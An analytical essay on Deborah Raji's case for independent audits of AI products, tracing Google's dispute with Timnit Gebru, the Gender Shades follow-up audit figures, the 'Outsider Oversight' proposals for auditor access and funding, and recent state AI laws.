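Google would reject the third step because it denies firing Gebru. But Raji's argument doesn't depend much on the word "fired". Even if Gebru resigned, Google cut off her account while she was away and let her find out from someone who reported to her. Dean acknowledged in February that the company should have handled the matter with more sensitivity, according to Kahn (2021) in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*.

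Google's better defense is that it based its decision on standards. A company could be fully committed to ethics research and still refuse to put its name on a bad paper. On this account, Gebru's departure resulted from a disagreement over quality and her own ultimatum, so it is weak evidence of how Google responds to unwelcome findings.

Google's order to retract the paper or remove its employees' names only partly fits this defense. Removing the names would not have filled any gaps in the survey, and the two outside authors could still have published it. It would have separated Google from the paper, which Google might have wanted either because it thought the work was poor or because it found the work embarrassing. The second review points more toward embarrassment. Google conducted it after the paper had been approved, kept the reviewers anonymous, and allowed Gebru's manager only to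 read their objections aloud. If Google had mainly wanted to improve the paper, it would probably have sent her the comments.

A Google spokesman also defended the company by telling Bloomberg that hundreds of its employees worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in the previous year. Those figures are evidence of investment, but they can't show what happens to papers the company dislikes. After Gebru left, the Waymo study went ahead on the condition that Waymo would review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them. In February, Dean gave Google's lawyers a permanent role in decisions about sensitive research.

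Raji's doubt was therefore reasonable, though the evidence for it is stronger on research than on inclusion. Google promised changes on inclusion and promoted Croak, but only after thousands of people had protested, so these steps are weak evidence of its earlier commitment. Mitchell's firing adds little to the argument, because Google accused her of breaking security rules and might have fired her for that whatever it thought of her research.

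## Raji's case for research and audits independent of the company

Raji's doubts about Google in December 2020 fitted an argument she had been developing since 2018, that companies fix their AI products when outsiders test them and publish the results. Her first evidence came from the aftermath of Gender Shades, a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that sells Face++. They sent the companies the results that December and named them publicly in February 2018. They borrowed this sequence from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw warn the maker privately before publishing.

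In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) reported what the companies did next. On August 21, 2018, during Raji's first summer as a student researcher at Google, the two researchers retested the three products on the same photographs of members of parliament, which included roughly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. They also tested products from Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, which had responded publicly to the first study. They calculated each error rate as the share of detected faces that the software assigned to the wrong gender.

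| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
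| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All five products still did worst on darker-skinned women in 2018. Amazon's software misclassified almost a third of them and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The best evidence that the audit caused the improvements is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they released their new versions. IBM released its version 66 days after the private warning, and Microsoft released its version after 189 days. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested those two in 2017 and they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse start. Amazon's later results do support the argument. By October 2019, after Raji and Buolamwini had named the company too, "Saving Face" found a gap of only half a point in Amazon's gender results. "Saving Face" used different photographs, so the figures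 aren't strictly comparable, but the photographs alone are unlikely to explain such a large change.

IBM's figures show why it matters who does the measuring. IBM built a copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. That threshold may be reasonable when using the product, but it leaves out the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong.

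Public pressure had a narrow effect. The companies improved at guessing gender, the task the auditors had tested. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined 189 algorithms, many of which did far worse on Asian and African American faces when checking whether two photographs showed the same person. In June 2020 IBM, Microsoft and Amazon all said they would stop or pause sales of face recognition to police. Nationwide protests over racial equity were under way by then, so it is hard to say how much the audits influenced those decisions.

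### Raji's arguments after leaving Google

NeurIPS (2020), a large machine learning conference, scheduled a talk by Raji for December 11, 2020, nine days after Google cut off Gebru's account. Her CV gives its title as "AI Resistance and the Five Stages of Corporate Grief". The talk was part of the *Resistance AI Workshop* (2020), whose organizers wanted researchers to resist AI that concentrates power in a few hands. No transcript or abstract of the talk is known, so the title can't be used as evidence of what Raji thought about Gebru's removal.

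Her 2022 book chapter "Facing the Tech Giants" is nearly as hard to use. Racial Justice x Technology Policy's *Tech Policy Resources* lists the works the chapter cites, including an article on the paper that Google ordered Gebru to retract, reports of wrongful arrests after bad face recognition matches, and coverage of Amazon's role in a federal research program on AI fairness. The list shows that she was reading about company influence on research, but it doesn't show what she concluded.

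Raji explained her position much more fully in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), an article about a plan she was to present at the university's AI institute. She said that companies "have not been reliable sources of information" about how well their own products work. She argued that their internal audits usually take place before release and concentrate on the people who will use the product, which for policing software means the police rather than the people they stop. Companies also rarely publish the results.

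In the 2020 paper on SMACTR, Raji and her co-authors had counted early timing as an advantage of internal audits. That is compatible with her later support for outside audits, because a check before release can stop a bad product but can't find harm that appears only once people are using it. By 2021 her emphasis had shifted from explaining how a company could examine itself to asking the government to help outsiders do it.

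Outsiders already did much of the auditing, but Raji told Stanford HAI that they "are not afforded any legal protections". She proposed a national system for reporting harm, a board to certify and oversee auditors, and a legal requirement that companies give certified auditors access through a regulator. She thought the Federal Trade Commission could run much of this because it already had broad powers to obtain information from companies. She conceded that auditing was a young field without professional standards, but thought people AI was already harming could not wait for it to mature.

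### The design in "Outsider Oversight"

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three Stanford co-authors, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho, turned the proposal into a longer argument. The paper compares 13 kinds of audit in other fields, including organic food, nursing homes and company accounts, and reviews research on what makes audits work.

They use "first-party" for a company's audit of its own product and put many AI ethics teams in that category. A "second-party" audit is done by a customer or someone the customer hires. A "third-party" auditor is supposed to be independent, but they distrust the label. They think such an audit may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and faces few consequences afterward.

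Google is their first example of a conflict of interest. They write that researchers on its internal AI team were "dismissed and blocked from publishing critiques" of large language models, a technology that later became central to its product plans. Raji therefore put her name to the view that Google had fired its critics. Google disputes part of that account, but it did order a retraction, which is enough to support their point.

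**Choosing what to audit.** SMACTR has no step for deciding which systems to audit. Raji and colleagues proposed a national incident reporting system that would let the public influence that choice. Regulators could look for products that attract repeated complaints and encourage auditors to inspect them. Complaints about nursing homes have predicted how the homes perform at later inspections, which is some evidence for this approach. However, people in low-income and minority neighborhoods are less likely to report problems on their streets, and the same could happen with algorithms. Raji and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to seek out reports from minority groups, and companies and public bodies to disclose which algorithms they use, because people can't complain about a system they don't know exists.

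The authors wanted to accredit public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics, who may prefer new questions over ones that matter to the people affected. An in-house team mostly answers to the company's principles and its customers' needs, whereas an outside auditor could test a product against the law. Instead of asking "Is there bias?", the authors suggest asking, for example, whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act.

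Opening the field to more people creates a problem of quality. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey that Raji co-wrote, cataloged 438 individuals and 189 organizations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them. It warned that without agreed practices, claims that a product has passed an audit are hard to verify. Food safety inspections have a similar problem. In one study that Raji and her colleagues cite, inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made such inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and her colleagues preferred professional accreditation to government licensing, which tends to reduce the number of practitioners and has an uncertain effect on quality.

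The design most directly addresses the interest an internal auditor shares with the company by changing who chooses or pays the auditor. A regulator or accreditation body would choose, or a central fund would pay. In a two-year randomized trial of environmental audits, auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they were inspecting. Familiarity can also make auditors lenient, even without a direct payment. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were easier on businesses they had inspected before. But an auditor who stays longer learns more, and it might take a long time to understand the data behind a large platform's housing advertisements. The design leaves it to an oversight board to decide whether auditors should rotate.

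They were asking for more independence than most of the third-party audit schemes in their own survey provide. In six of the ten, including those for children's products and financial statements, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. All six require accreditation, which may make up for some of the lost independence.

Raji and colleagues call lack of access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Every scheme in their survey gives auditors some confidential information, so they reject trade secrecy as a reason to keep auditors out. They propose giving auditors access through an intermediary, limited to what the audit requires. NIST already does something similar in its face recognition tests, where companies run their models through a special interface without handing them over.

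A company can't fire outside researchers, but it can sue them or cut off their access to data. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivered ads, and Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups that scrutinized it. Raji and her coauthors wanted professional standards to help define when auditors would be safe from legal liability. Auditors who sold a company's information to a competitor or mishandled private data could lose their credentials.

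These protections would do little for an employee. Someone in Gebru's position would still need the company's permission to publish and could still lose her job. The authors mostly avoid this problem by moving the important audits outside the company.

A public registry would hold at least a summary of every audit, so a company could not hide a bad result or use publication review to soften it. Regulators could use the results to enforce the law, investors and customers could put pressure on the company, and auditors would return to check that it had kept its promises. Repeated audits had already found that Facebook still allowed discrimination in job and housing advertisements after it said it would stop.

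Publishing audit findings has drawbacks and doesn't always work. Raji and her co-authors cite a study of restaurant hygiene grades in ten jurisdictions, which found that the grades were often inflated or inconsistent and that grading took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. They didn't propose giving auditors the power to stop a product, and they deliberately avoided saying whether their reforms should come through legislation, regulation or voluntary rules. A company can therefore ignore a published finding unless someone else is willing to act on it.

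### Access and money

The most practical objection to outside audits is that insiders know more. A legal right to data would not remove this advantage. When Facebook agreed to share data with social scientists, they got incomplete releases with no clear guide to what the data meant, whereas an employee could have asked the engineer who collected it.

A regulator that controls access can also overlook problems. NIST tested face recognition regularly for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru did not need permission for that study because they used products any developer could buy. A system that allowed only accredited audits might have delayed it. Accreditation is therefore safer as a way to get extra access than as a condition for testing products at all.

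Raji and colleagues accept that internal audits are valuable but say that society can't rely on them alone. This is a sensible answer to the objection about access. Outsiders can check whether the company acted on what its own staff found. Raji and colleagues also acknowledge that their reforms may depend on each other, since better access might achieve little if the auditor isn't independent.

Funding is a harder problem, because outside researchers also need someone to pay them. Raji's career shows that a researcher can be more or less independent. She did the SMACTR work as a fellow of the Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. According to her CV, she later had a Mozilla fellowship worth $120,000 a year and a $500,000 grant from the MacArthur Foundation. Grants like these free a researcher from depending on the company she is studying, but few people get them, and foundations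 have their own priorities.

Gebru, who founded and now runs the independent Distributed AI Research Institute, has called for a broader separation. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview by Satyanarayana (2026) for Scientific American, she described AI research as "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said her first priority was to separate its incentives from corporations and the military. "The funding needs to come from a different place," she said.

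The central fund in "Outsider Oversight" would be a more modest change. Companies could pay into it, as long as they didn't choose the auditor or control the fee. That could work for audits, where a regulator can specify the question in advance. It would help less with research like the language model paper, because Gebru and her co-authors chose a question that no regulator had asked. Raji's demand suits that kind of research better, although she did not say in the interview where the money should come from.

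Raji and Gebru agree more closely about existing law. In an October 2026 Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, Gebru accused technology leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to escape liability under existing laws. If auditors tested for violations of housing law, as Raji suggests, such laws would be easier to enforce.

### Company-run evaluation and the law in 2025 and 2026

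Raji has made no known direct statement in 2025 or 2026 about companies evaluating their own models. Her CV lists her as a co-author of two 2025 policy reports, the "International AI Safety Report" and the "California Report on Frontier AI Policy", which the state's governor commissioned. Both are collective works, so their recommendations aren't necessarily her personal views.

The abstract of a talk Raji gave on behalf of Berkeley on February 26, 2026, is mostly about methods for evaluating AI (Bay Area Science, 2026). Developers commonly evaluate AI by scoring it on a fixed set of data, and Raji proposed adding incident reports, simulations of how people would use a system at work, and small pilot experiments. Her examples came from healthcare and government. She also repeated her 2022 concern that policymakers were adopting audits without building the institutions that audits need.

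Others have argued more bluntly against company-run evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, started a nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most advanced AI models. In August, after AI companies disclosed that their systems had been involved in hacking incidents, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the incidents only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. People who rely on voluntary disclosure can't know how many incidents remain secret.

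State law has begun to reduce that dependence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, which gives employees some of the help that "Outsider Oversight" did not. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in both laws on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Brundage's group wants auditors to examine the whole company, not just individual models, much as "Saving Face" called for auditors to look at how developers build their products.

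Illinois went further on audits in July 2026, when it became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Raji is not known to have commented on the law. How much the audits can reveal will depend on who selects and pays the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to see. The word "independent" doesn't settle this. Raji and colleagues noted that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act used it for auditors whom the audited company would choose and pay.
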